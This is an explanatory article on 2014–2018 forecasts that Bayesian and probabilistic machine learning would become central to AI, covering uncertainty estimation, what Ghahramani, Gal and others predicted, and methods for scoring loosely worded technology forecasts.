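# Forecasts that probabilistic machine learning would become central to AI, and how they turned out

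## What is probabilistic machine learning, and how does it differ from ordinary deep learning?

Probabilistic machine learning uses probability distributions to represent uncertainty, including uncertainty about which model is right. Ordinary deep learning, the technique behind current chatbots and image classifiers, searches for one good set of internal numbers and uses it for every prediction. A fully probabilistic method keeps many possible sets, weights each by its plausibility, and averages their predictions. Between about 2014 and 2018, several prominent researchers argued that AI systems would need to represent their own uncertainty, and that probabilistic methods would therefore be central to AI.

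*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed "scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict, with explicit uncertainty about its theories, and would pursue no goals. The proposal relies on probabilistic methods that, as far as Bengio, Cohen and colleagues knew, nobody had yet tried at the scale of the largest AI models. How the older forecasts turned out is therefore some evidence about how soon such a system could be built.

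### Ordinary training

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations whose results depend on adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training usually starts from random weights. The training program runs examples through the network and measures how far the outputs fall from the correct answers, a quantity known as the loss. It then works out, for every weight, which direction of change would reduce the loss, moves all the weights a small step that way, and repeats until the loss stops falling much. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, write the goal as a minimisation:

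ŵ = the weights w that give the lowest average loss on the training data

The result, ŵ, is a point estimate, meaning a single best-fitting set of weights. For a classifier, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. Minimising this loss means choosing the weights that make the training labels most probable, a method statisticians call maximum likelihood.

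A point estimate does little harm when the data closely determine the weights. In a large network, though, many settings of the weights generally fit the training examples about equally well but give different answers on an unfamiliar input. Bengio and colleagues attribute overconfident predictions to the standard training objectives, which score these settings alike and so do not penalise choosing one arbitrarily.

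### The Bayesian alternative

Bayesian methods take their name from Thomas Bayes, the eighteenth-century author of the theorem behind them. They treat the weights themselves as uncertain. Two formulas carry the whole approach, and Ghahramani (2015), in *Probabilistic machine learning and artificial intelligence*, derives both from the elementary rules of probability. The formula for learning is:

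P(θ | D) ∝ P(D | θ) × P(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters and D for the data. P(θ) is the prior, the probability of each setting of the parameters before any data arrive. P(D | θ) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if that setting were the right one. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one gives the posterior, the probability of each setting given the data. When more data arrive, the old posterior serves as the new prior.

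The formula for prediction is:

P(y | x, D) = ∫ P(y | x, θ) P(θ | D) dθ

The prediction for answer y to question x is the average of the predictions from every setting θ, weighted by each setting's posterior probability. A neural network that keeps an exact or approximate posterior over its weights and predicts in this way is called a Bayesian neural network, and the field that builds them is called Bayesian deep learning.

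Averaging distinguishes probabilistic machine learning from ordinary deep learning more than the prior does. Engineers often add a penalty on large weights to the loss, and Arbel and colleagues point out that minimising this penalised loss is the same as finding the peak of the posterior under a bell-shaped (Gaussian) prior. An ordinary network can thus have a prior of sorts, but it still keeps only the weights at the peak instead of averaging over the posterior.

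### Two models and one event

Suppose that, given the data on a new drug, two models each have posterior probability one half. Model A gives a 0.9 chance that a patient reacts badly, and model B gives a 0.1 chance. The Bayesian prediction is the average, 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if both models gave a 0.5 chance. In the first case, the uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right, and more data would help determine that. In the second, a bad reaction is as likely as not under either model.

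Uncertainty about which model is right is called epistemic, and uncertainty from noise in the outcome is called aleatoric. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses a simple method to measure both for a yes-or-no event, splitting the total variance of the prediction into two parts. If p is the probability a model gives the event, the aleatoric part is the average of p(1 − p) over the models, and the epistemic part is the variance of p between them.

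| | Model A | Model B | Average | Noise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models disagree | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Models agree | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

If the next patient reacts badly, the learning formula raises model A's posterior from 0.5 to 0.9, because that outcome was nine times as probable under A as under B. The predicted probability of a bad reaction in the following patient then rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the disagreement term drops from 0.16 to about 0.06. When both models give 0.5, the same observation changes nothing.

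A point estimate that happens to land on model A gives 0.9 from the start, and nothing in that output shows that an equally good model gave 0.1. Bengio and colleagues base their safety case on a very similar example. If two explanations fit the data equally well and one implies that an action is harmful, they want to average the probability of harm over both, rather than rely on a confident answer from whichever one training happened to produce.

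The average prediction alone leaves out some information. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) cites the statistician Ronald Fisher's remark that not knowing the chances of two outcomes is different from knowing that they are equal. A predicted probability of 0.5 could mean either. Averaging can also hide a correct minority of predictions. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, where a good share of 100 sampled predictions favoured the right class but the average wrongly favoured "truck". Estimating epistemic uncertainty therefore requires looking at the spread of predictions before averaging them.

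### Why the averaging is hard

The average over two models is quick to compute, but an exact average for a neural network would require running the network for every possible setting of its weights. Ghahramani mentions a translation network with 384 million parameters. Even if each parameter could take only two values, the number of possible settings would have more than 115 million digits. Rescaling the posterior so that it adds up to one requires a sum over the same settings, and Arbel and colleagues describe both calculations as intractable for neural networks.

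Ordinary training escapes this because it only has to find one good place. A program that follows the slope of the loss downhill can stop when it gets there, while a program that computes the Bayesian average has to account for every region with appreciable probability, including regions that the slope never leads to. Ghahramani describes this as the difference between optimisation and integration, though he adds that various methods turn one problem into the other. In practice, researchers approximate:

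- Markov chain Monte Carlo takes a random walk through the possible weight settings, with rules that make it visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Averaging the predictions along the walk gives the right answer in the limit of infinitely many steps.
- Variational inference replaces the true posterior with a simple distribution, such as a separate bell curve for each weight, and adjusts that distribution until it is as close to the true one as its shape allows.
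- The Laplace approximation starts from a network trained in the ordinary way and fits a bell curve around the point estimate, using the curvature of the loss there to set the width.
- Dropout at test time reuses a common training trick, which switches off a random part of the network at each step. If the switching continues when the network makes predictions, repeated runs give different answers, and their spread serves as a rough measure of uncertainty.
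- A deep ensemble consists of several networks, trained separately from different starting points, whose predictions are averaged.

The last of these needs no Bayesian methods, but *Position* (Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues, 2024) includes it among the ways of approximating a posterior, with each trained network as one sample. The methods differ a good deal in the computing resources they need and in how well they approximate the posterior. For example, Laplace and simple variational methods typically describe the posterior around one peak, although a neural network's posterior has many.

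A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It assigns probabilities directly to the possible curves through the data, rather than to a network's weights. To learn how an organism responds to a chemical, for instance, one can start with a distribution over smooth dose-response curves and narrow it with each measurement. The remaining uncertainty is small near the measured doses and grows away from them. Under fairly general conditions, a neural network with random weights and infinitely many hidden units is equivalent to a Gaussian process.

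### Three meanings of "probabilistic"

Researchers use the word "probabilistic" for several properties that need not occur together, which is much of the reason the old forecasts are hard to judge.

In its broadest sense, "probabilistic machine learning" covers any system whose outputs are probabilities. An image classifier that gives "cat" 0.8 and "dog" 0.2 qualifies, as does a language model that gives a probability to each possible next word. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* observes that such predictors often rely on a single hypothesis learned from the data, and so leave out epistemic uncertainty. The probabilities also don't have to be calibrated. In a calibrated system, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are correct. Many networks are not calibrated, even though their outputs add up to one.

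Other models are probabilistic because they contain hidden random variables, quantities that nobody observes directly and that have to be inferred from what is visible. In Ghahramani's medical example, a rare disease has a prior probability of about 1 in 90,000. If the patient shows a certain symptom, the probability rises to about 0.0009, and if a genetic marker is also present, to 0.06. The disease is the hidden variable, and its probability changes with the evidence. But the model's parameters, such as the chance that a patient with the disease shows the symptom, are fixed numbers assumed to be known.

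The most demanding use requires a posterior over the model's parameters or its structure, such as which variables influence which or how many layers a network should have. Such a posterior distinguishes a Bayesian neural network from an ordinary one, as the example of models A and B illustrates.

A forecast that AI would become probabilistic could mean, narrowly, that systems would represent uncertainty about their own parameters or structure or, more broadly, that they would be trained to output probabilities. The medical model has fixed parameters, so it fits only the broader meaning.

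The choice between the two readings makes a large difference because many neural networks satisfied the broad one before anyone made the forecasts. Yoshua Bengio, who now leads the work on scientist AI, co-wrote the 2003 paper *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*. Ghahramani cites it among the neural-network work that does "not overtly represent" uncertainty about structure or parameters. Elsewhere in the same article, he calls the translation network with 384 million parameters "a probabilistic model". Both statements are correct because the first uses the narrow reading and the second uses the broad one.

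### The field between 2012 and 2015

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a deep network on graphics processors and achieved exceptional results on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark. Arbel and colleagues date the current era of deep learning from that result. Deep networks made similar advances in speech recognition around the same time, and soon afterwards one nearly matched the best systems for translating between English and French. The standard approach was to fit a point estimate to a large data set.

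Bayesian methods were strong in academic machine learning. Kevin Murphy's 2012 textbook was subtitled *A Probabilistic Perspective*, and graphical models, which represent a problem as a network of linked random variables, had for two decades been the dominant way to build complex probabilistic models from simple parts. Ghahramani reported that GaussianFace, a face-recognition method built on Gaussian processes, outperformed both humans and deep learning. Researchers were also using Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new experiment according to what remains uncertain, to tune the training of deep networks.

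A well-informed observer in 2015 could therefore expect the two traditions to merge, with deep networks providing flexibility and Bayesian inference representing what the networks had not learned. There was no consensus on this. Ghahramani, an advocate of the probabilistic approach, wrote that it had only recently become mainstream in AI and that researchers still disagreed about how important it was to represent uncertainty fully.

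## What was predicted between 2014 and 2018, and by whom?

Most of the forecasts came from researchers who worked on probabilistic methods. Zoubin Ghahramani, then professor of information engineering at Cambridge, made the broadest forecasts. Yarin Gal, who had written several papers with him, made the most specific forecasts about safety. Most of the rest came from two surveys, a start-up founder and some technology journalists. As originally worded, the forecasts were narrower and more hedged than "AI will become Bayesian".

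### A central role in AI

Ghahramani published his review in *Nature* in May 2015, in the same issue as a review of deep learning. He argued that many aspects of learning and intelligence "depend crucially" on representing uncertainty carefully with probabilities. Near the start, he wrote that significant challenges remained but that "the coming decade promises substantial advances" in AI and machine learning "based on the probabilistic framework". In his last sentence, he wrote that probabilistic modelling "will continue to play a central role" as AI and machine learning systems grow more powerful.

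The forecast about the coming decade has a natural end date, May 2025, but Ghahramani didn't specify what would count as substantial. His closing sentence has neither a date nor a measure. By writing "continue", he predicted that the probabilistic framework would keep the central role in machine learning, robotics and AI that his abstract said it already had. He did not write that Bayesian methods would replace deep learning.

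He also limited his subject to problems "where uncertainty is really a key ingredient", for instance because a decision depends on how uncertain one is. He said he would not focus on pattern recognition problems with plentiful data, such as recognising speech, classifying images or predicting words in text. Predicting words in text later became the main training task for chatbots, so if this limit applies to the whole article, little of it bears on chatbots. The closing sentence, however, is about AI systems in general.

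Near the end he offered a way to tell the problems apart, saying that a probabilistic approach is important where uncertainty plays a central role. His forecast therefore depended partly on what people would want AI systems to do.

### Ghahramani's reasons

Some of his reasons come from the theory of rational belief. Cox's axioms are requirements for representing beliefs sensibly, and they imply that degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability. The Dutch-book theorems support a similar conclusion by showing that only beliefs that follow these rules are safe from bets that guarantee a loss. Suppose a system gives probability 0.6 to rain tomorrow and also 0.6 to no rain. It will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and another 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it stays dry, so it spends £1.20 to win exactly £1, whatever the weather.

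These arguments are about what coherent beliefs look like. An engineer could accept them and still train a point estimate, because exact Bayesian averaging is computationally infeasible for a large network. Ghahramani acknowledged this, writing that probabilistic machine learning "often defines how to solve a problem in principle" but that the central challenge was to do so efficiently in practice.

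Ghahramani also answered the objection that a posterior is unnecessary when there is a lot of data. Under certain conditions, as data accumulate, the posterior of a model with a fixed number of parameters shrinks to a single point around the maximum likelihood estimate, which is roughly what ordinary training looks for. He replied that some Bayesian models, such as Gaussian processes, have in effect infinitely many parameters, so their predictions should keep improving however much data arrives. He also pointed out that many large data sets are collections of small ones. A hospital may hold millions of records but only a few for each patient, so a model of one patient will be uncertain unless it uses information from similar patients. Hierarchical Bayesian models do this by linking the individual models together.

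His reply about small data sets is convincing for the examples he used, medicine and product recommendations. It is less obviously relevant to a single network that learns from everybody's text at once, and he claimed it only for "many" large data sets.

In *Big Learning with Bayesian Methods*, a survey revised as late as 2017, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2014) gave a different argument for Bayesian methods. They argued that powerful computers let researchers build networks with billions of parameters, while the useful information in data grows more slowly than its volume. Models therefore gain capacity faster than there is information to fill it, and they overfit, meaning that they learn quirks of the training examples that do not hold elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues concluded that Bayesian methods were "becoming increasingly relevant in the big data era" as a protection against overfitting.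 Ghahramani, who also favored Bayesian methods, had described almost the opposite problem. He wrote that for many applications with huge data sets, the main concern was that the model would be too simple. Techniques that need less computation, such as dropout, also reduce overfitting, so a reader could agree with Zhu and colleagues about the problem without adopting Bayesian methods.

### Probabilistic programming and other tools

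Ghahramani's boldest language was about probabilistic programming, in which a researcher writes a model as a computer program and leaves the inference to a general-purpose engine. The program makes random choices to simulate data. Given real data, the engine samples runs of the program that are consistent with it to estimate which random choices probably lay behind it. In Ghahramani's example, a biologist simulates how certain proteins regulate genes, supplies the measured gene activity, and gets back the proteins' probable activity, which nobody had measured.

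He wrote that probabilistic programming "could prove revolutionary for machine intelligence and scientific modelling". Deriving and coding an inference method by hand often took months. He expected an engine that did this in minutes or seconds to "massively accelerate the deployment of machine learning systems". He mentioned in a footnote that DARPA, the American defence research agency, was funding a major programme in the area.

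He attached more conditions two years later, in his Strachey Lecture of early 2017, which the University of Oxford released as a podcast. He said that the approach could revolutionise scientific modelling "if our vision actually plays out", and that scientists would have to be willing to write their models as probabilistic programs and share them.

In the 2015 review, Ghahramani also made forecasts about particular tools. He wrote of data compression, "Future advances in compression will come with advances in probabilistic machine learning." He based this on a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, which ties the shortest possible encoding of data to its probability distribution, so a better probabilistic model allows a smaller file. Ghahramani noted that some of the best compression programs of the day were equivalent to Bayesian models of sequences.

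Ghahramani was more careful about the Automatic Statistician, which his group was building to find a good model of a data set and explain it in plain English. A prototype already wrote 5- to 15-page reports on measurements taken over time. He wrote that such efforts "may ultimately result in AI systems for data science". In the 2017 lecture he made a rare short-term prediction that the system would be released in a couple of months, while admitting that he kept promising a release "very soon".

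Much of the rest of the review depends on Ghahramani's claim that modern inference methods could already handle millions of data points, which made probabilistic methods "computationally competitive with traditional methods". If he was right, the main obstacle to Bayesian methods was already gone for many problems, but if the claim held only for some kinds of model, the forecasts needed a further breakthrough that he did not predict. He did not distinguish Bayesian neural networks from the other methods in that sentence.

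His other talk of the period was the Posner Lecture at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In its abstract, *Probabilistic Machine Learning*, Ghahramani (2015) described probabilistic modelling as "one of the principal approaches" to designing algorithms that learn. The abstract lists much the same research frontiers and makes no forecast.

### What deep learning lacked

By 2017 deep learning had won at Go and produced passable descriptions of photographs, and Ghahramani opened the University of Oxford lecture with praise for it. He then listed the limitations that he thought researchers should work on next:

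- Neural networks need a lot of data, often millions of examples. He added that, given the size of the models, it was surprising how few examples were enough.
- They take a lot of computing power to train and to use.
- They are poor at representing uncertainty.
- Adversarial examples, inputs that someone has constructed to mislead a network, easily fool them into giving wrong answers with great confidence.
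- They are finicky to optimise, and their designers have to make many choices about architecture.
- They are generally black boxes that lack transparency and are hard to trust.

He connected the adversarial examples to uncertainty. He said a system could make mistakes, but should not make them "really confidently", because then nobody would know when to trust it in health care or in a self-driving car. He wanted calibrated systems, so that a car could act on an estimated 0.1 probability that a pedestrian is ahead. He said people were already working on all of the limitations, and he did not say that Bayesian methods were the only way to fix any of them.

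Later in the lecture he listed the tasks that need probabilities: forecasting, making decisions, learning from scarce or incomplete data, building personalised models, compressing data, and discovering models automatically. For decisions, he said it was "hard to imagine" not representing uncertainty "at some level". The phrase "at some level" leaves open which part of the system would represent the uncertainty. For example, a program that plans a car's route could handle probabilities even if the network that recognises pedestrians had only a point estimate.

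He concluded that the probabilistic framework "isn't the only way to do machine learning" but is a useful organising principle, compatible with deep learning and even with logic. He had also remarked that ordinary neural networks fall "very squarely within the world of statistical models", because engineers usually train them to maximise a likelihood. He did not predict a contest between Bayesian methods and deep learning.

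Gal gave a similar diagnosis in a 2017 slide presentation, *Bayesian Deep Learning*. He praised deep learning for its simplicity, software and ability to scale. He then listed its faults, with the note "No uncertainty!" beside them: networks could not indicate how uncertain their outputs were, were uninterpretable and easy to fool, lacked solid mathematical foundations, and relied "crucially" on big data.

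### Decisions that could cost lives

Gal made the most careful case for uncertainty as a safety measure in his doctoral thesis (2016). In its opening chapter, *The Importance of Knowing What We Don't Know*, he considered situations where mistakes by systems that learn from labelled examples could endanger people. In some of these situations, he wrote, adapting decisions to the model's uncertainty "might be key to preventing unintended behaviour". He distinguished this from other work on AI safety, which mostly concerned systems that learn by trial and error and may exploit flaws in how their designers reward them.

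Gal started with a harmless example, in which a network trained to tell dog breeds apart is given a photograph of a cat. The network has to name a breed, and an ordinary one may do so with high confidence. Gal wanted the answer to come with a warning that the picture was unlike anything in the training data. People often read a classifier's output probabilities as confidence, but he pointed out that they do not provide this warning. A point estimate can give a class a probability close to 1 for an input far from any training example.

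He also gave more serious examples of the same failure. A doctor who relies on software to read a scan should know when the software is "essentially guessing at random". He cited the first death involving an assisted driving system, in which a component failed to distinguish the white side of a turning trailer from a bright sky. If the component had detected that its output was uncertain, it could have alerted the driver to take over. For critical systems such as nuclear power plants, he suggested passing uncertain inputs to a human.

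All of these proposals need an uncertainty estimate that is high exactly when the network is wrong. In the driving example, the warning would have come only if the component's uncertainty had been high for that trailer against that sky. Gal offered the example as an illustration and did not claim to have tested it, so his "might" is appropriate. He was writing more about what systems should do than about what companies would build.

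The same argument had reached the press by January 2018, when *MIT Technology Review* ran an article that Low (2018) reposted on a blog. Dustin Tran, who was working on the problem at Google, told the magazine that a self-driving car without a measure of its own uncertainty "can make a fatal error". Ghahramani, by then also chief scientist at Uber, said he wanted a "rock-solid framework for deep learning" that would make it easier to represent uncertainty. His statement described a goal for software tools, with no date or estimate of how widely people would use them.

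### Learning from less data

Supporters also expected Bayesian methods to let deep learning work with less data. One route was active learning, in which the model chooses which examples a human should label. When labels are expensive, as they are when a specialist has to examine each scan, it makes sense to request them only for cases where the model is uncertain. Gal wrote in his thesis that this could cut the amount of data needed "by orders of magnitude".

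Gal's presentation included an experiment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. He estimated the network's uncertainty by using dropout at test time, which requires no change to the way the network is built. He then compared several rules for choosing which images to label against random selection. The best rule favoured images whose most probable label still had a low probability. With it, the network needed 120 labelled images to reach 10% error, compared with 255 with random selection. To reach 5% error, it needed 295, compared with 835.

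Active learning therefore needed two to three times fewer labels than random labelling, on an easy task. This saving is useful, but it reaches orders of magnitude only when compared with labelling the entire data set. Active learning also did not clearly outperform methods without Bayesian uncertainty. With 1,000 labels, the best active-learning rule reached an error of 1.64%, while a method that also learned from unlabelled images reached 1.32%.

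The psychologist Gary Marcus made the stronger commercial claim, that his start-up would surpass the deep learning systems of Google and Facebook. Metz (2016), in *Uber Buys a Mysterious Startup to Make Itself an AI Company*, reported both this promise and Uber's purchase of the company, Geometric Intelligence, which Marcus had founded with Ghahramani. The company included thirteen other researchers and would not describe its technology.

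In February 2017, *Wired* returned to the subject under the headline "AI Is About to Learn More Like Humans—with a Little Uncertainty". The introduction on its audio page, WIRED's *AI Is About to Learn More Like Humans*, was less definite. It described neural networks as flawed enough that "some wonder" whether they were a viable path to more advanced AI. According to a blog copy of the article, *AI Is About to Learn More Like* (2017), Marcus said his team's systems could learn tasks from a little data, as people do, and could surpass deep networks. The journalist added "Or so he said". The article presented probabilistic programming as one of many techniques benefiting from the excitement about neural networks, along with reinforcement learning and evolutionary computation.

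Marcus was more guarded about a particular task. In an undated interview with the publisher Packt, he said it was "not clear" to him that adding more data would make big data-driven systems accurate enough to drive in Manhattan. He said they might reach 99.99% accuracy, which would still be much worse than a human driver. He did not rule out that enough data could work, or predict that a Bayesian system would do better.

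### Deep networks joined to Bayesian models

Several writers expected a division of labour, with deep networks handling perception and a probabilistic model doing the reasoning. Wang and Yeung (2016), in *Towards Bayesian Deep Learning*, argued that "a real AI system" had to think as well as see, read and hear. They took thinking to include causal inference, logical deduction and dealing with uncertainty, and judged it "apparently beyond the capability of conventional deep learning methods". They wrote that graphical models were "still more powerful and flexible" for this kind of inference.

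Wang and Yeung's main example was a doctor who notices a dark spot on a scan. The spot helps the doctor diagnose the disease, and what other symptoms suggest about the disease helps the doctor judge whether the spot is a tumour. If a network reads the scan first and passes on only its conclusion, the diagnosis can't affect how the scan is read, and the network's uncertainty is lost. Wang and Yeung wanted a single probabilistic model in which the reading of the scan and the diagnosis inform each other. They used "Bayesian deep learning" only for such combined models and treated Bayesian neural networks as a separate topic, so their use of the term is narrower than the usual one.

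The applications they could survey in 2016 were recommender systems, models of the topics in documents, and control. They expected "an increasing number of other applications", including link prediction, community detection, active learning and Bayesian reinforcement learning. They also expected the combined models to become "more and more scalable" as Bayesian neural networks became more efficient. Both predictions are about growth from a small base, and both could come true without the largest AI systems adopting the approach.

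In *Future Research*, the last chapter of his thesis, Gal (2016) expressed a related hope for language. Deep networks modelled language well but did not explain the linguistic principles they used. He wrote that by interleaving deep networks with interpretable Bayesian models, "we could answer many of these open problems". He ended by hoping that his framework would "lay the foundations of a new and exciting field of study". This hope is separate from any forecast about adoption, because a scientific field can exist without its methods reaching commercial products.

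Gal had shown mathematically that training with dropout can count as approximate Bayesian inference. Since most networks of the time used dropout or something similar, he concluded in the same chapter that many deep learning systems already "perform approximate Bayesian inference". On that view, much of deep learning was Bayesian in 2016, whether or not its builders intended it. But they normally switched dropout off before making predictions, so they did not get the uncertainty estimates that Gal cared about.

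The statistician Andrew Gelman suggested a similar arrangement in the title of *Designing an animal-like brain* (Gelman, 2016), a blog post about a paper by Brenden Lake and three other cognitive scientists. In his design, "black-box" deep learning algorithms would solve problems, and an approximately Bayesian "consciousness" would try to make sense of their results. Gelman offered this as a design idea and made no prediction about it.

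Marcus (2018) came closest to saying that deep learning would fail without help. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, he set out ten concerns and suggested that other techniques "must" supplement deep learning to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of human abilities. He did not single out Bayesian techniques, and combining deep learning with symbolic rules or a search procedure would also fit his proposal.

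### Doubts at the time

Supporters of Bayesian methods expressed some of the clearest doubts. Zhu and colleagues reported that people were often sceptical of using these methods for big data, and that practitioners found them too slow even for small problems. They saw "a large gap in practice, with very few real applications" for flexible models that grow with the data. Attempts to infer the structure of a deep network had worked only on toy examples. They also noted that TensorFlow and other convenient software had greatly helped deep learning in industry, while Bayesian platforms were not comparable and made poor use of graphics processors.

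Wang and Yeung wrote that Bayesian neural networks had not spread widely because they did not scale, but thought recent advances might change this. Gal wrote that some of the newer versions "haven't really caught-on", perhaps because they were impractical. He said a practical method would have to handle large data sets and complex models, require no changes to existing architectures, and be easy to explain to people outside the field. He used dropout to try to meet these conditions.

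A reader commenting on Slashdot (2017), a technology news site, raised a different objection. The reader called the contrast between deep learning, which needs a lot of data, and Bayesian programming, which needs little, "a false dichotomy". Bayesian models need few examples, the reader argued, because their designers build a lot of structure into them, whereas a neural network usually starts with none. A network trained on a large collection of images has also acquired structure, and may need only a few examples to learn something new. An anonymous comment is weak evidence of what experts thought, but the argument is sound and applies to any forecast that rested on the amount of data deep learning needed.

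Ghahramani came closest to calling Bayesian methods indispensable when he wrote that "many aspects" of intelligence "depend crucially" on the careful probabilistic representation of uncertainty. He did not say that every capable system would need a posterior over its weights, and in 2017 he said explicitly that the probabilistic framework was one way among others. Gal's "might be key" applies to some safety-critical decisions. The strongest versions of the forecast therefore go beyond what the two main forecasters wrote in these texts.

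### The claims and their hedges

| Date | Source | Claim | Scope | Hedge or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, revised to 2017 | Zhu and colleagues | Bayesian methods are "becoming increasingly relevant" | Protecting large models against overfitting | Needs new inference methods to overcome a computational bottleneck |
| May 2015 | Ghahramani | The coming decade "promises substantial advances" | AI and machine learning based on the probabilistic framework | "Significant challenges remain"; the article's focus excludes pattern recognition with plentiful data |
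| May 2015 | Ghahramani | Probabilistic modelling "will continue to play a central role" | Ever more powerful AI systems | No hedge, but no date or measure |
| May 2015 | Ghahramani | Probabilistic programming "could prove revolutionary" | Machine intelligence and scientific modelling | "Could" |
| May 2015 | Ghahramani | Advances in compression "will come with advances in probabilistic machine learning" | Data compression, including images | No hedge and no date |
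| May 2015 | Ghahramani | Probabilistic methods are "computationally competitive" | Data sets with millions of points | Describes 2015; efficient inference is still "the central challenge" |
| 2016 | Gal, opening chapter | Using model uncertainty "might be key to preventing unintended behaviour" | Medicine, driving and critical systems | "Might", and only in some situations |
| 2016 | Gal, last chapter | Hybrid models could help to explain language; a new field will form | Research | "Could" and "my hope" |
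| 2016 | Wang and Yeung | More applications and better scaling | Tasks that combine perception and inference | No numbers and no date |
| Early 2017 | Ghahramani, University of Oxford lecture | Trustworthy systems need calibrated uncertainty | Forecasting, decisions, scarce data and personalisation | "Isn't the only way to do machine learning" |
| February 2017 | Marcus, in *AI Is About to Learn More Like* | His team's systems could exceed the powers of deep networks | Learning from a little data | "Could"; the journalist was sceptical |
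| January 2018 | Tran, in the article reposted by Low | A car that does not know its uncertainty "can make a fatal error" | Self-driving cars | States a risk and predicts no particular method |
| 2018 | Marcus | Other techniques "must" supplement deep learning | Artificial general intelligence | Does not single out Bayesian methods |
| Undated | Marcus, interview with Packt | More data alone may not make driving systems accurate enough | Driving in Manhattan | "Not clear to me" |

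## How can loosely worded forecasts be scored fairly?

Most of the forecasts from 2014 to 2018 give no date, measure of success or probability. Researchers who grade old technology forecasts often run into this problem, and how they handle it changes the results a good deal.

### How earlier forecasts did

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, graded 81 forecasts of what military technology would be like in 2020. The forecasts came from five 1990s sources, including an adventure novel. Ten senior army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A technology counted as available if someone had built and tested a working system, put it on sale, or used it, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76. If a score of at least 0.5 counts as a hit, the hit rate is 81%. It rises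 to 89% if a forecast only had to name a direction of research that still looked promising.

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) tested the predictions for 2009 that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had published ten years earlier. They split his text into 172 statements and gave these to nine volunteers in random order to assess. Of the 531 assessments, 27% were "true", 15% "weakly true" and 11% "could not be classified". They reported a success rate of 42%, which counts both "true" and "weakly true". Leaving out the unclassifiable assessments would raise the rate to 48%, and accepting only "true" would lower it to 27%. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned gave him 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147.

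Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, was stricter about timing. The event had to happen close to the predicted date, with an allowed error of 30% of the forecast period, so an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. Mullins checked 435 forecasts from 16 documents, on subjects from population to spaceflight, and 152 succeeded. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) had used the same 30% rule in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. According to Kott and Perconti, the forecasts in that study had a success rate of 38–39% for periods of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones.

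*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called "very likely" in 1967. A panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | 81, on military technology | A working system, with partial credit | 76% (81% or 89% under looser rules) |
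| Armstrong and colleagues | 172, by Kurzweil | True or weakly true by 2011 | 42% |
| Mullins | 435, on many subjects | Right event, within 30% of the forecast period | 35% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, over ten years ahead | Right event, within 30% of the forecast period | 14% |
| Albright | 100 innovations for 2000 | Good and timely, in a panel's judgement | Under 50% |

It is unclear which of these rates should apply to forecasts about probabilistic machine learning. Forecasts about computing have tended to do better than others. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communication were correct, and Kott and Perconti's average was 0.87 for information technologies and 0.65 for physical ones. But Ghahramani relied mostly on expert judgement, and Mullins found that only 16% of forecasts based on expert opinion succeeded, compared with 48% of those that extrapolated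 numerical trends. However, 60 of Mullins's 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study, and half of the trend forecasts were United Nations projections of urban and rural population. The gap may therefore reflect those documents more than experts in general.

A commenter in the online discussion *How feasible is long range forecasting* objected to treating the title's question as yes-or-no. The spread of hit rates supports that objection.

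### Five steps

Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's study for the funder Open Philanthropy. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from past forecasting exercises, partly because the forecasts were so imprecise. One of his examples is a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet fits that description in different decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

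He also pointed out that an imprecise forecast can still be judged if all reasonable interpretations give the same answer. This is a good reason to score each forecast about probabilistic AI under both the narrow and the broad reading. The vagueness does little harm if the two scores agree, and reporting both lets readers see where they differ.

The procedure is:

1. Quote the claim from the original text, including its hedges.
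2. Decide whether it is a claim about need, method or adoption.
3. Fix a date.
4. Write a test that an outsider could apply with public evidence.
5. Score the claim as met, partly met, not met or untestable, under each reading.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend judging only what the forecaster wrote at the time, because people misremember their own failed predictions as correct. They also warn against strengthening or weakening a claim when making it testable, which is easy to do by accident, for instance by shortening "many aspects of intelligence" to "intelligence".

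Claims about need, method and adoption require different evidence. "Systems must know what they do not know" is a claim about need, and a suitable test is whether systems without that knowledge make serious mistakes they would otherwise avoid. "Bayesian inference will supply it" is a claim about method, which can be tested by independent comparisons with techniques that need less computation. "Leading systems will use it" is a claim about adoption, which can be checked against developers' technical descriptions of their systems.

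These claims can easily have different outcomes. A car maker might discover that uncertainty estimates prevent accidents and then get those estimates from a deep ensemble. Or Bayesian inference might give the best estimates but require too much computation for anyone to use.

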